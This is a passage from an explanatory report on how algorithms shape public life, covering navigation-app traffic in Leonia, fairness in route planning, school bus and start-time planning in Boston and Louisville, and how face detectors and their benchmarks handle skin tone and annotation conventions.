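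Leonia passed new rules within weeks, covering about 55 streets for nine hours a day. The state's transportation commissioner rejected them on their wording alone. The Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey sent the matter back to her because the law required her to examine the borough's evidence first (*In re Leonia Borough Ordinance Numbers 2018-15, 2018-14, and 2018-17*, 2020). She did so and rejected the rules again, and the court upheld that decision (*In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17*, 2022).

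The commissioner found that the borough still relied on a traffic report from 1998, had no certification from its own engineer, and would create new traffic problems and hazards. She also found that Leonia's rush-hour patterns were "not attributable to cut-through traffic exiting the highways" and using local streets to reach the bridge. If that is right, Leonia is a weak example of a town overrun by traffic from navigation apps, although it is the best known.

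It may not be right. The judges asked only whether the evidence reasonably supported the commissioner, and their short opinion does not explain how the department made its traffic counts. Leonia said that its own counts over three years supported the closures, but those counts could not show what the apps had done, because nobody knows how many drivers would have come without the apps. Following a sample of cars from the highway exits to the bridge, and asking the drivers how they chose their route, would settle much of this.

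It would not settle who has a claim to the streets. Zeigler said that the closures sent commuters back "to where it belongs", meaning the highway and the main roads. Waze applauded Leonia's efforts but described the general problem as one of spreading congestion across public roads, "big and small". These are different views of what side streets are for, and a route planner has to reflect one of them, even if it weighs every side street only by travel time.

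### Simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome

*The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) simulated the morning peak in three Italian cities. It found nearly the opposite of the usual account, which is that navigation apps take drivers off the highway and send them past people's homes.

Cornacchia and colleagues used GPS records from private cars to estimate how many trips people make between each pair of one-kilometre squares. They then requested routes for those trips from six services: Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom, one of which tries to save fuel. The traffic simulator SUMO simulated the cars' movement through the streets, including queues at lights and slowdowns in congestion. In each simulation, a randomly chosen share of the cars, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, followed one service's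 advice. For the other cars, the simulator multiplied each road's travel time by a random number between 1 and 5, to imitate drivers' imperfect knowledge, and then chose the fastest route. The researchers ran every combination of service and share ten times, in both light and heavy traffic.

The table shows what happened in heavy traffic when everybody followed an app, compared with nobody.

| | Florence | Milan | Rome |
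|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the number of road segments that any car used | 11.8–14.3% | 3.8–6.9% | 9.7–14.3% |
| Share of CO₂ emitted on highways and main roads, no app | 17.6% | 9.9% | 26.0% |
| Same share, everybody using an app | 36.3% | 26.4% | 33.7% |

Highways and main roads make up only about 6% of the network. Carbon dioxide harms the climate equally wherever cars emit it, but in these simulations it rose and fell almost exactly with noise, soot and nitrogen oxides, which affect people nearby. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that the shift towards highways and main roads may widen social inequalities, since the neighbourhoods beside them are often on the outskirts. Residents of quiet streets in the centre would presumably welcome the shift.

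The effect on total emissions was mixed. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services reduced emissions per car by 19–22% when everybody used them. In Rome, four of the six services eventually raised emissions above their level with no app, and Bing Maps raised them by 9.1%. TomTom's fuel-saving version followed much the same pattern as the others. As on Pigou's town road, a route that would save fuel for one car saves less when everybody takes it.

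A test on an artificial grid of streets helps explain this. When all the cars had the same start and destination, emissions kept falling as more of them followed the fastest route, even though they used fewer roads. When Cornacchia and colleagues added a second stream of traffic crossing the first, the benefit levelled off because the two streams' fastest routes met in the middle.

None of this refutes Leonia's complaint. The researchers deliberately left out accidents and roadworks, so the simulated cars followed routes for typical traffic, whereas Leonia's worst days were when something had gone wrong at the bridge. The study also left out Waze because it offered no public access to its routes. Apps could easily draw drivers to the main roads on an ordinary morning and send them down side streets when those roads are blocked. Cornacchia and colleagues cite earlier studies in which routing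 moved traffic from highways to local streets.

The size of the shift also depends on how the study simulates drivers without an app. Real drivers who do not know a city may keep to the main roads, but the random numbers often led the simulated drivers off them. If so, the study overstates the apps' effect. The results held when the largest random number was 3 or 7 instead of 5, but changing that number only tests how far drivers stray, not whether they prefer main roads.

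### Fairness between drivers

Several research groups have tried to make routing fairer. Jalota, Solovey and colleagues (2021), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment*, start from the complaint of the drivers whom an efficient plan would leave on Pigou's highway. They measure unfairness between two places by dividing the longest travel time among the routes in use by the shortest. The highest such ratio is the score for the whole map. A planner then looks for the lowest total travel time that keeps the score below a chosen limit.

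On Pigou's roads, a limit of 1.5 means the town road must take at least 40 minutes, so two-thirds of the drivers have to use it.

| | Share on town road | Time on town road | Average time | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best average | 1/2 | 30 min | 45 min | 2 |
| Limit of 1.5 | 2/3 | 40 min | 46.7 min | 1.5 |
| Selfish choice | all | 60 min | 60 min | 1 |

Finding the best plan under such a limit is hard on a real map, so Jalota and colleagues instead minimise a mixture of total travel time and the quantity that the selfish outcome minimises, which has no clear economic meaning. The result lies between the selfish outcome and the plan with the least total travel time. On Pigou's roads, the average travel time is 60(1 − x) + 60x² and the other quantity is 60(1 − x) + 30x². Mixing them equally gives the two-thirds in the table. On models of real road networks, this method could halve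 unfairness while adding at most 2% to total travel time. Jalota and colleagues also work out tolls that would lead drivers to choose these routes.

The bottom row of the table is a reason for caution about giving up a little efficiency for a large gain in fairness. Selfish choice gets a perfect fairness score, yet no driver is better off under it than under the best average, and half of them lose 30 minutes. The measure only compares drivers' trips with one another, so the score can be perfect even when every trip is slow. There is still a practical argument for using it, since people may stop following an app that keeps sending them the long way round. Another option is for drivers to take turns. If every driver used the highway on alternate days, each would average 45 minutes.

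Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, use a similar measure in *Fairness and Optimality in Routing* (2025), but treat drivers as individuals instead of as a divisible stream of traffic. A plan's envy-ratio is the smallest number α for which no driver's trip costs more than α times the trip of another driver with the same start and destination. At a ratio of 1, no driver has reason to envy another, and a plan is nearly envy-free if its ratio is close to 1.

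In an example adapted from Gollapudi and colleagues, two drivers choose between two roads. The short road takes 10 minutes per car on it, and the long road takes 10 minutes per car plus another 19. If the drivers separate, their trips take 10 and 29 minutes, for a total of 39. If they share the short road, each trip takes 20 minutes, for a total of 40. Separating is more efficient by one minute, but one driver's trip takes 2.9 times as long as the other's, which is an envy-ratio of 2.9. When the delay on each road grows linearly with the number of cars, as it does here, Gollapudi and colleagues prove that the most efficient plan can have an envy-ratio of up to 3. The ratio is at most 2 in a Nash equilibrium, where no driver could save time by switching routes alone. The total travel time in the best equilibrium is at most 1.577 times the lowest possible total.

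They tested the idea on New York's road network with invented trips between eight regions. In their plan, which was an equilibrium, the most envious driver's trip took 3% longer than a comparable driver's. The gap was 33% when the program gave each driver in turn the fastest route available, which is roughly how navigation apps work, and 116% when it gave each driver the route that added least to everybody's total travel time. Total travel time typically differed by only 1% or 2% among the three plans. They also show that a firm sending several trucks on the same trip can make the trucks' travel times more equal by rotating the good and bad routes among them.

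Both measures compare only drivers who share a start and a destination. Gollapudi and colleagues explain that other trips may differ in length for reasons unrelated to fairness. That is sensible, but it means that neither measure would count a neighbourhood with poor roads in every direction as unfairly treated if its residents are all equally delayed.

### Fairness between places

*Beyond Shortest Paths* (Ferrara, García-Soriano and Bonchi, 2025) considers how route recommendations affect the places along the way. In its hypothetical example, the city of Florence releases a tourist app that sends everyone from the railway station to the Uffizi Gallery by the same shortest path. An ice-cream parlour on a nearby street loses its customers, while a new one on the recommended path does very well.

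Their remedy is to choose routes by lottery. The app considers only forward paths, on which each step leads to a junction closer to the destination. A place is eligible if at least one forward path passes through it. The app sets the odds to make the smallest chance of a visit to any eligible place as large as possible. It then fixes the odds for places whose chances cannot be raised further and repeats the process for the rest. With two parallel streets and a parlour on each, half the tourists would take each street. In the Florence example, an eligible place's chance of being on the recommended route ranges from one in six to two in three, because some junctions lie on many more paths than others.

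Ferrara and colleagues compared this lottery with Yen's algorithm, a standard method for listing several of the shortest routes. They measured inequality in visits with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all places receive the same number. In tests across Florence, the lottery lowered the coefficient from 0.29 to 0.18, with routes about 4% longer on average. In Kyoto, the coefficient fell from 0.66 to 0.40, with routes about 8% longer. However, forward paths are not always short, and the method does not account for congestion because it assumes that travel times stay fixed.

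The lottery also assumes that everyone wants visitors. An ice-cream parlour does, but on a residential street in Leonia the lottery would guarantee each household a share of commuter traffic it doesn't want.

### People who never open the app

Before any of these three proposals appeared, Overdorf, Kulynych and colleagues (2018) raised a more general objection in *Questioning the assumptions behind fairness solutions*. They pointed out that Waze could give its users routes that satisfy some definition of fairness and still fill the streets along those routes with traffic. Fairness methods usually examine an algorithm's inputs and outputs, but the congestion appears only once people start driving. The methods also rely on the company that runs the app to apply them, so they tend to protect the company's users. Waze had no explicit way to hear from people who did not use it but were affected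 by its routing.

They also doubt that companies would act on such complaints. The objective that causes the harm may be exactly what the company wants, though engineers tend to describe such harm as an accident caused by a badly chosen objective or poor data. In their example from another industry, Uber could share out rides evenly among its drivers while still keeping wages as low as possible, which would leave the drivers equally underpaid.

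The proposals for fairness between drivers do not answer this objection, and on Pigou's roads they send more traffic through the town. Half the drivers go through it when average travel time is lowest. A limit of 1.5 on unfairness raises that to two-thirds, and perfect fairness between drivers sends all of them through. This is because the faster road in the example is the one with homes on it, and on another map a fairness limit might move traffic away from homes. Neither average travel time nor unfairness between drivers takes into account which road has the homes.

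Ferrara and colleagues come closer, because their method counts a shopkeeper whether or not she has the app. One could try to adapt it to unwanted traffic by minimising the largest chance of a visit. That would spread cars thinly over many streets, which might please people beside a main road in Milan. Leonia instead wanted commuters concentrated on the few roads built for them. Both groups are non-users with a reasonable complaint, and a planner cannot satisfy one without sending traffic towards the other.

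Overdorf and colleagues propose that the people affected should defend themselves from outside the system. Some already do so by reporting false road closures to Waze. *POTs* (2018), a longer paper by the same researchers, develops a more systematic method for Leonia and two other towns. It assumes that Waze sends drivers through a town whenever that is quicker than the highway, and calculates how to slow the town's streets until that route is no longer quicker. *Leonia's ban on commuter traffic along local roads* (2018) records that Kelcie Ralph, a planning researcher at Rutgers University, suggested much the same to Leonia at the start of the dispute. She recommended traffic diverters, narrower streets and one-way systems instead of a ban.

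This needs no cooperation from the company, because the app already uses travel times, which would reflect the slower streets. On Pigou's roads, obstacles that added 30 minutes to the town road would halve its traffic. At rush hour a trip by either road would still take 60 minutes, so neither commuters nor residents would lose time. But the obstacles would also slow residents during the rest of the day, when the road would otherwise be clear. On real roads the highway would slow down too, and some drivers would try the next town. Rosa's complaint about the closures would apply equally to speed bumps, and the towns best able to protect themselves would probably be the ones with money for engineers.

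The alternative is to include the burden on residents in the app's objective as a penalty, like the one for a street with a school. Waze, Leonia and a commuter from Edgewater would presumably all disagree about how large that penalty should be. When a public body chooses the objective, as with school buses, the people affected at least know where to take their objections.

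## School bus routing in Boston and Louisville

Boston and Louisville, Kentucky, both asked outside experts to plan their school transport by computer. Parents in Boston objected to how a plan would affect them if it worked. Louisville put its plan into practice, but the buses could not keep to it.

### Boston's bus routes

In 2017 Boston's school district held a competition for a better way to route its buses. The winners were Dimitris Bertsimas, a professor at MIT, and two of his doctoral students, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin. They described their method in *From School Buses to Start Times* (2019) and also published it that year in the journal PNAS.

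The program starts with the students' addresses and each school's opening time. It chooses the stop each student walks to, the order in which buses visit the stops, and which bus makes which trips. The plan must stay within limits on walking distance, time on the bus and seats, and get everyone to school before the bell. Within those limits, the program looks for the cheapest plan, which mostly means the one with the fewest buses.

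No computer can search every plan for a whole city, so the program works in stages. It assigns students to stops, then draws up several sets of routes for each school, some with a few long trips and others with more, shorter trips. Next it picks one set for each school, considering all the schools together. A bus that finishes a short trip early can go on to serve another school, so shorter trips can be useful even when they may look wasteful for one school. Finally, the program links the trips into a daily schedule for each bus.

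Bertsimas and colleagues report that the new routes saved Boston $5 million a year and took 50 buses off the road, with no loss of service. According to The 74, an education news site, the program did in 30 minutes what had taken ten employees 3,000 hours. Two years later the district was running about 2,800 trips, nearly 400 fewer than before.

Employees still adjusted the results. Route Fifty (2019), a news site for local government, reported that staff tracked late routes and gave drivers directions, because Google Maps is built for cars and a 70-seat bus can't easily make a U-turn. Delarue called the staff's work with drivers, principals and parents irreplaceable.

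### Start times and the choice of objective

Bus costs depend heavily on when schools start. Suppose a district has one high school and two elementary schools, and each needs ten buses for most of an hour. If all three start together, the district needs 30 buses. If they start at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, the same ten buses can serve them all.

The schools could take those three times in any order at the same cost. But teenagers who start early lose sleep, which is bad for their health, so the district may want to move the high school from 7:30 to 9:30. Someone then has to choose which elementary school will start at 7:30. If the school day lasts six hours, that school's pupils will go home at 1:30.

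Boston had well over a hundred schools, and Bertsimas and colleagues extended their method to choose a start time for each. In simplified form, the program minimises

Σ a(s, t_s) + Σ c(s, t_s, r, t_r)

The first sum runs over all schools and the second over all pairs of schools. School s starts at time t_s, and a is the burden this time puts on its students and families. The term c is the estimated cost of busing students to schools s and r, given both start times. The program improves a plan by changing the start times of a few schools at once. The final plan is good, but nobody can prove it is the best. The district can estimate c from maps and addresses, but setting a requires a value judgment, such as how to weigh teenagers' sleep against the number of buses.

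The researchers and the district wanted later starts for high schools and earlier finishes for young children, with priority for special education and no increase in the budget. In their plan, the share of high school students starting before 8 a.m. fell from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils dismissed after 4 p.m. fell from 33% to 15%. According to an essay in The Regulatory Review, the whole overhaul, including the routes, could save up to $15 million a year. Boston's School Committee unanimously approved the start-time reform in December 2017.

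### The parents' revolt

The district announced the new times that month, and angry parents marched on City Hall. Some schools would have ended at 1:30 p.m., leaving a parent who works until five to find three and a half hours of child care. The district dropped the plan on 22 December.

Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, helped the protesters but later had second thoughts, which he describes in *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*. On the day the district gave in to the protests, the Boston Globe published an op-ed by Ito and Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union. They told readers not to blame the algorithm, which had done what school officials asked, and criticised the political process that had set its priorities. Delarue and Martin read the op-ed and asked to meet Ito.

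The researchers showed Ito a photograph of the protesters. Nearly all of them were white, though white families made up about 15% of the district's public school population. The researchers also told him that the existing start times were unfair, mostly to lower-income families, and that the plan tried to correct this. Ito concluded that the plan would have been much better for the majority and that privileged families had blocked it.

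This is a serious argument, but a photograph shows only who came to City Hall. Parents with inflexible jobs may have been the least able to attend and the worst hit by a 1:30 dismissal. A plan that is fairer to poorer families on average can still be very hard on some of them.

The new bus routes had not caused a similar revolt, probably because they had few obvious losers. Reordering stops can reduce the number of buses needed without making anyone's day much worse. Start times are harder to change because the good ones are scarce, and giving one to a high school usually means taking it from another school. Bertsimas, quoted by K-12 Dive, said that parents whose own children lose out find it "hard to see the big picture". That is true, but they may also understand the big picture and still think their children would lose too much.

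Ito concludes that residents should have been able to understand and debate the priorities before the program applied them. The researchers had surveyed and met parents, but the parents did not know everything that went into the plan, and its general benefits seemed vague compared with a specific change to their own day. Ito suggests deliberative polling, in which a representative group of residents spends several days discussing policy goals. He also praises a simulation that the Globe published after the plan failed, which let readers change the weight given to cost, parents' preferences and students' health and see the effects.

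Ito goes further and says that people who understood the aims would have agreed that the new schedule was better on the whole. Perhaps they would, but a study he cites suggests that they might still have opposed it. People in the study approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save many pedestrians, but said they would never buy one. A parent could likewise approve of the district's priorities and still protest against the 1:30 dismissal. Public debate would still have helped, since the district might have learned early that parents could not accept such a dismissal and ruled it out. Ito says the researchers could have added that kind of constraint.

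### San Francisco's spreadsheets

Delarue and Martin later worked with Lian on school start times in San Francisco. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) describes how they built interactive spreadsheets that let principals, parents, administrators and transport coordinators compare schedules, find out what was feasible and see how much improving on one goal would worsen results on another. These groups converged on a schedule that addressed their concerns.

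In Boston, the researchers combined the competing goals into a plan, and most parents didn't see how it would affect them until it was nearly final. In San Francisco, a principal who disliked a start time could look for a better one and see which other schools would have to change theirs. Seeing these trade-offs doesn't remove the conflict, but it makes it clear that the conflict is with other families rather than with a computer.

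*Let's Have a Conversation* attributes Boston's failure to people feeling excluded from the process. That only partly fits Ito's account, since Boston did hold meetings and surveys, but parents had no way to test alternatives. The spreadsheets may explain San Francisco's success, but two cities are too few to be sure, and San Francisco's scheduling problem was smaller. The 2026 paper examines whether language models could replace the spreadsheets by answering questions and proposing schedules in conversation.

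### Louisville, 9 August 2023

Louisville's district, Jefferson County Public Schools, was short of bus drivers, so it hired AlphaRoute to plan new start times and routes that needed fewer drivers. AlphaRoute's chief executive, John Hanlon, had been Boston's head of school operations. The new schedule and routes began on 9 August 2023, the first day of the school year, together with a new plan for assigning students to schools.

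Some buses never came that morning, and some children did not get home until almost 10 p.m., according to the local television station WDRB (2023). The district closed its schools for the next six school days.

The school board commissioned a review from the consultants Prismatic Services. Satellite tracking recorded 1,854 morning arrivals at schools, and 68% of them came after the bell. In the afternoon, 16% of recorded arrivals were more than 45 minutes after dismissal. Prismatic Services warned in *An Assessment of the Transportation Program* that the tracking system may have wrongly marked some buses late, but thought this was unlikely to explain all the late arrivals.

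### Half the time at every stop

AlphaRoute asked the district for the figures its program needed. The district replied with several guesses, some marked with a question mark, and AlphaRoute then noted down its own figures.

| | District's answer | AlphaRoute's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each stop | "60?" seconds | 30 seconds |
| Extra time for each student | "10?" seconds | 5 seconds |
| Arrival before the morning bell | "15-20?" minutes | 5 minutes |
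| Wait at a school before the next run | probably 5–10 minutes | 5 minutes |

By the district's figures, a bus that picks up 50 students at 12 stops would stand still for 20 minutes and 20 seconds, exactly twice as long as by AlphaRoute's. If the district was right and the bus makes three runs in a morning with no spare time between them, it falls about 10 minutes further behind on each run. The plan schedules it to arrive 5 minutes before each bell, so it reaches the first school about 5 minutes late, the second 15 and the third 25.

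The records from 9 August show the same pattern. Of the recorded arrivals, 45% were late at schools that started at 7:40, compared with 74% at schools that started at 8:40 and 82% at those that started at 9:40. Drivers' unfamiliarity with their routes would also have caused delays, but the delays continued after the first day. In a survey that began in December, 56% of principals whose schools started between 7:40 and 8:10 said that their last bus arrived by the bell, while none of those whose schools started at 9:40 or later said so.

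These figures do not show that 60 seconds was correct. The district's representative apparently did not know whether it was, and AlphaRoute never asked whether students in wheelchairs needed longer to board. Someone could have checked by timing students as they boarded a few buses.

Such errors were more dangerous because the program was designed to minimise the number of buses, so it would use any delay its constraints permitted if that saved a bus. Some district staff thought they had told AlphaRoute that buses could come up to 40 minutes after dismissal only in exceptional cases. The plan allowed such delays generally, so some children had to wait at school even when the buses ran on time.

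### Children missing from the data

Prismatic Services found that the plan almost entirely left out two schools, Byck Elementary and W.E.B. DuBois. It had no stops for about 1,500 students whom the district had allowed to stay at their old schools, or for special education students from five schools. Some routes required children to cross wide roads without a crosswalk. Some directions had drivers turning round in the middle of a street, the kind of mistake Boston's employees were there to catch.

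The estimated number of riders, by contrast, was probably too high. AlphaRoute received a list of everyone entitled to a bus, and nobody had regularly counted who took one. According to Louisville Public Media's *Audit reveals JCPS botched transportation rollout* (2024), the district told the public that 67,000 students rode its buses, but state data suggested about 50,000. The plan may therefore have reserved seats for students who never rode, and still allowed too little time for the actual riders.

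After the first day, AlphaRoute pointed out that the district had added about 5,000 stops to its routes, in some cases without updating the travel times. Prismatic Services replied that at least some of these stops repaired faults in AlphaRoute's plan. Its estimates of the stops needed to correct AlphaRoute's omissions and other faults add up to 5,018, almost exactly the number added. The match is weak evidence because the categories may overlap and neither the company nor the district could say why each stop was there. Both explanations can be true, because if the plan left children out, staff had to add stops, and adding them by hand would have made a tight timetable worse.

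### Who was responsible

AlphaRoute disputes much of the review. It denies overlooking nearly all the students at two schools, and says it delivered a finished plan in May, before the district asked for a new one based on new data (Louisville Public Media's *JCPS busing contractor disputes audit findings in report sent to school board* (2024)). It also accuses Prismatic Services, which advises districts on bus routes, of a conflict of interest. Prismatic stands by its findings and says the files AlphaRoute delivered in May were incomplete. The district accepted nearly all its recommendations but objected to how the lead auditor had presented them, according to Louisville Public Media's *Pollio, top JCPS staff send board a formal response to transportation audit* (2024).

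Whoever is right about May, the district had warnings before August. It had largely excluded its own transport department from the planning. When the department's route coordinators saw the finished routes in mid-July, they found many of the faults and worked 35 days in a row trying to fix them. Several days before school began, district leaders had a list of more than 70 schools where they expected buses to be 20 to 30 minutes late, but they still went ahead.

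*AI bus route fail* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, argues that the choice of objective usually matters more than the method used to pursue it. It notes that Louisville had cut its routes from 730 to 600, which was bound to make them longer. If the total work stayed the same, the average route would be about 22% longer.

This is partly right. The district's stated objective was efficiency for the sake of the students, with later starts for teenagers, less crowded buses and shorter rides. AlphaRoute's response began with "reduce bus count" and left out crowding and ride length, although its other notes did set limits on both. But minimising buses does not by itself explain what happened on 9 August. With realistic times at the stops, the same program with the same objective would have reported that it needed more buses or that no plan fitted the timetable. The district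 would then have known in advance that it had too few drivers.

This is the main difference from Boston, where parents could believe every prediction about the start-time plan and still reject it. Better data would not have settled whether teenagers' sleep mattered more than a 1:30 dismissal. In Louisville, everyone wanted children to reach school on time, and better data would have exposed the problem. Talking to the bus drivers might have corrected the time allowed at each stop, but a public debate about priorities would not have.

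### The buses Louisville gave up

The failure left the district with a dispute much like Boston's. The district still had too few drivers, so it decided to stop busing most students at magnet schools, which offer special programmes and draw students from a wide area, for the 2024–25 school year. The consultants had warned that this would be inequitable, and the local NAACP, a civil rights organisation, feared that it would take opportunities from low-income students. James Craig, a member of the school board, said it would be negligent to open the school year with more routes than drivers. Even with an accurate model of how many routes its drivers could cover, the board would still have had to decide which children should lose their bus.

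Prismatic Services argued that the district would hardly have taken such a drastic step unless AlphaRoute's work was at fault. This is weak evidence, since a driver shortage could have forced the same cut even if the routes were good.

Louisville's more recent problems have been smaller. In August 2026, some parents complained that a new bus-tracking app had confused them on the first day of school, Essex reports in *JCPS parents face first-day frustrations with new bus tracking app*. Later that month, the district blamed a mapping error for moving a sixth-grader's stop to an unsafe road. It moved the stop back to her family's driveway less than a day after WDRB first covered the story, according to Schanie in *JCPS blames mapping error for moving 6th grader's bus stop*.

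## Face detection and the question of what counts as a face

In December 2009 Wanda Zamen, who is white, and Desi Cryer, who is Black, tried out a Hewlett-Packard (HP) computer whose webcam could follow its user's face. The camera stayed in its default position when Cryer moved around, but panned, zoomed and focused on Zamen when she came into view, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *HP's 'racist' webcam*. The failure was obvious to non-experts, as it was with Louisville's late buses. Millions of people watched the pair's YouTube video, in which Cryer joked that "Hewlett-Packard computers are racist".

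Ferguson's *HP Investigating Alleged Racist Facial-Tracking Software* (2009) reports that the video went online on 10 December and HP answered on the 21st. The Register's *HP probes 'racist' webcams* (2009) quotes the answer from HP's Tony Welch, who said the software used standard algorithms that measured the contrast between the eyes and the upper cheek and nose. He said they might fail if too little light fell on the user.

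Face detection means finding whether and where an image contains a face, without identifying whose it is. Cryer's face was clearly a face, but a blurred head in a crowd or a portrait on a wall is a less clear case. Researchers who test detectors have to decide how to treat such cases, and their decisions affect how large a gap they find between groups.

### How detectors find faces

Welch's account matches one of the older methods. In *When the Algorithm Itself Is a Racist*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2016) write that HP probably used a descendant of a 1992 method by Chetverikov and Lerch, which looks for the pattern of dark and light blobs that eyes, cheekbones and a nose make.

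Suppose such a detector requires the cheek to be at least 40 units brighter than the eye, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 255. In good light, one person's cheek measures 180 and her eye 60, a difference of 120. A second person, with darker skin, has a cheek at 100 and an eye at 40, a difference of 60. The detector finds both faces. If the light falls by half, all four numbers fall by half, and the differences become 60 and 30. The detector now finds only the first person's face.

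HP and Cryer could therefore both be right, HP about the lighting and Cryer about the camera. Poor light reduces the contrast in everyone's face, but faces that start with more contrast can still meet the requirement. Lowering the requirement from 40 to 25 would make the software detect the second person again, but also mistake more shadows and patterned curtains for faces.

In 2001 Paul Viola and Michael Jones made the contrast method much faster and used a learning algorithm to choose and weight the contrasts from example images. Their detector compares the total brightness of neighbouring rectangles. It checks each patch of the image in stages and drops the patch as soon as it fails one, so it spends little time on areas such as blank walls. *WIDER FACE* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2015) credits this work with starting much of the field's later progress.

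Other detectors look for skin colour, so somebody has to specify in advance what colours skin can be. Sandvig and colleagues describe a 1996 program for finding people in pictures that defined skin colour by fixed ranges of hue and saturation. Its first formula gave too much weight to light skin, and its designers had to adjust it. Because a camera records the same skin differently in different light, such a program might work fairly in Singapore and unfairly in Finland, or the reverse. A detector that looks for the outline of a head against the background depends less on skin colour, but may have trouble with dark hair in front of a dark wall.

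Most recent detectors are neural networks that learn from labelled examples. YOLO, a widely used family of them, divides an image into a grid and outputs possible boxes for each cell, with a probability for each box. The network may learn to rely on contrast or skin colour if either helps on the training images, even though nobody specifies them. What it detects as a face therefore depends on which faces people collected and labelled.

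Sandvig and colleagues go too far, taken literally, when they conclude that the choice of algorithm "delegates the ability to define a face". If HP's software had defined what a face was, Cryer would not have had one, and HP would have had no reason to apologise. HP's staff and people who watched the video judged the software's results against an ordinary idea of a face and saw that they were wrong.

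No one checks the output of a webcam in someone's home, so until a user complains, whatever the algorithm responds to counts as a face. HP seems not to have tested its camera enough on Black users, which Sandvig and colleagues call a notable mistake. They also think it fruitless to ask whether anyone at HP intended the result. But the choice of a detector, unlike the choice of a shortest-path algorithm, can affect whose faces go undetected.

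### Tiny, hidden, blurred and drawn faces

Testing a detector requires images in which people have already marked the faces. Jain and Learned-Miller describe how hard this was for the 2,845 news photographs in *FDDB*, their 2010 benchmark. They first looked for an objective rule for doubtful cases. A rule based on how much of the face is visible did not work well, because eyes are more informative than other parts. They also could not say how many pixels a face needs.

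In the end, Jain and Learned-Miller asked several annotators about each image region and relied on how far the annotators agreed. They had already excluded anything less than 20 pixels high or wide. The annotators had to reject a region if they could see neither eye, though glasses counted as visible eyes, or if they could not judge the face's position, size or direction. A head turned away from the camera therefore did not count as a face. After these exclusions, 5,171 faces remained.

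An earlier set of annotations for the same photographs came from an automatic detector, so using it as ground truth would have favoured any new detector that resembled the old one. Annotators therefore started again by hand. Even so, a skin-colour classifier supplied the first guess at the outline of each face, and a person then checked and adjusted it. If annotators accepted guesses that were nearly right, some of the classifier's errors may have stayed in the ground truth.

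WIDER FACE, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues published in 2015, is much larger, with 393,703 faces in 32,203 images. Its annotators drew a rectangle around every "recognizable" face, tightly enclosing the forehead, chin and cheeks. One person drew each box and two others checked it. Partly hidden faces also got a box and an estimate of how much was hidden, and separate labels record how blurred each face is. Faces of 10 pixels or less got an "Ignore" flag, which normally means that finding them doesn't affect a detector's score. A sharp face 15 pixels high therefore counts as a face in WIDER FACE but not in FDDB.

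The annotation policy for WIDER FACE doesn't cover faces on posters or in paintings. FHIBE, Sony's 2025 dataset, avoids the question by including only pictures of actual people and excluding drawings, paintings and reflections. There may be no general answer. A phone that focuses on a poster behind its owner has made a mistake, but a program that blurs faces in street photographs to protect privacy might need to blur the poster too, especially if it shows a real person.

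Each of these lines is a reasonable way to deal with a vague category, but a detector's score then describes its agreement with one benchmark's conventions. Those conventions also cover where the edges of a face lie, even when nobody doubts that it is a face.

### Intersection over union

A detector reports a box, and somebody has to decide whether it is close enough to the annotator's box to count. The usual measure is intersection over union, or IoU:

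IoU = area where the two boxes overlap ÷ area that the two boxes cover together

Intersection over union (IoU) is 0 if the predicted and labelled boxes do not overlap and 1 if they are identical. The prediction counts as a hit if the IoU reaches a cut-off, often 0.5.

Suppose a detector draws a box 100 pixels wide and 80 high, entirely inside the annotator's box. The overlap is then the area of the detector's box, 8,000 pixels, and the combined area is the area of the annotator's box.

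| Annotator's box | Combined area | IoU | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes the hair, 100 × 130 | 13,000 | 0.62 | hit | miss |
| Leaves out the hair, 100 × 100 | 10,000 | 0.80 | hit | hit |

At a cut-off of 0.65, the same prediction on the same photograph is a miss against one annotator's label and a hit against the other's. The annotators followed different rules about where a face ends, and neither is wrong. The choice of rule could also create a gap in scores between groups. If annotators included the hair, a detector that located everyone's features equally well would score worse on people with tall hairstyles.

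In 2015, Yang and colleagues tested four existing detectors, each of which drew boxes in its own way, so they rescaled each detector's boxes to fit WIDER FACE's convention before scoring them. This was fair to the detectors, but it shows that the raw scores would have mixed up the ability to find a face with the use of that convention to outline it.

A difference in how tightly the annotator and the detector draw their boxes lowers the IoU more for small faces. If the annotator's box extends 5 pixels beyond the detector's on every side, the IoU is 0.83 for a detector box of 100 by 100 pixels. For one of 20 by 20, the IoU is 0.44, which counts as a miss even at a cut-off of 0.5.

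Yang and colleagues also used IoU to train their own detector, treating patches whose IoU with every face was below 0.5 as examples of non-faces. The network could therefore learn to classify a patch containing little more than a pair of eyes as a non-face. Jain and Learned-Miller also ask how to score a detector that marks the two halves of one face separately. Under their rule, at most one of the boxes can be a hit, and the other counts as a false positive.

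A webcam needs only a rough position to follow its user, so little of this matters for that task. A face recognition system, which compares faces to decide whether they belong to the same person, may need a more exact box. A cut-off chosen for one purpose can make a detector look worse, or more biased, than it is for another.

### Two studies from 2022

In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested how degrading photographs affects face detectors. They made 75 damaged versions of each of 66,662 images from four datasets, using 15 kinds of damage, such as blur and snow, at five levels of severity. They then ran all 5,066,312 images, including the originals, through six detectors, at a cost of $17,507.55. Three of the detectors came from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and three from academic research.

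Damage to the images generally caused more errors for people who looked masculine, were older, had darker skin or were dimly lit. Overall, the commercial detectors were more robust to damage than the academic ones, but the gaps in errors between groups of people were generally no smaller.

None of the four datasets came with ground truth that suited the test, so Dooley and colleagues used each detector's own output on the undamaged image as the reference. This avoids depending on the annotators' conventions, because a detector that always leaves out the hair is not penalised for it. However, it measures consistency instead of accuracy. Faces that a detector missed on the undamaged image dropped out of the comparison, so a webcam that never found Cryer's face, in good light or bad, would have no errors counted against it for that face. If more of the missed faces belonged to darker-skinned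 people, the study understates the gap.

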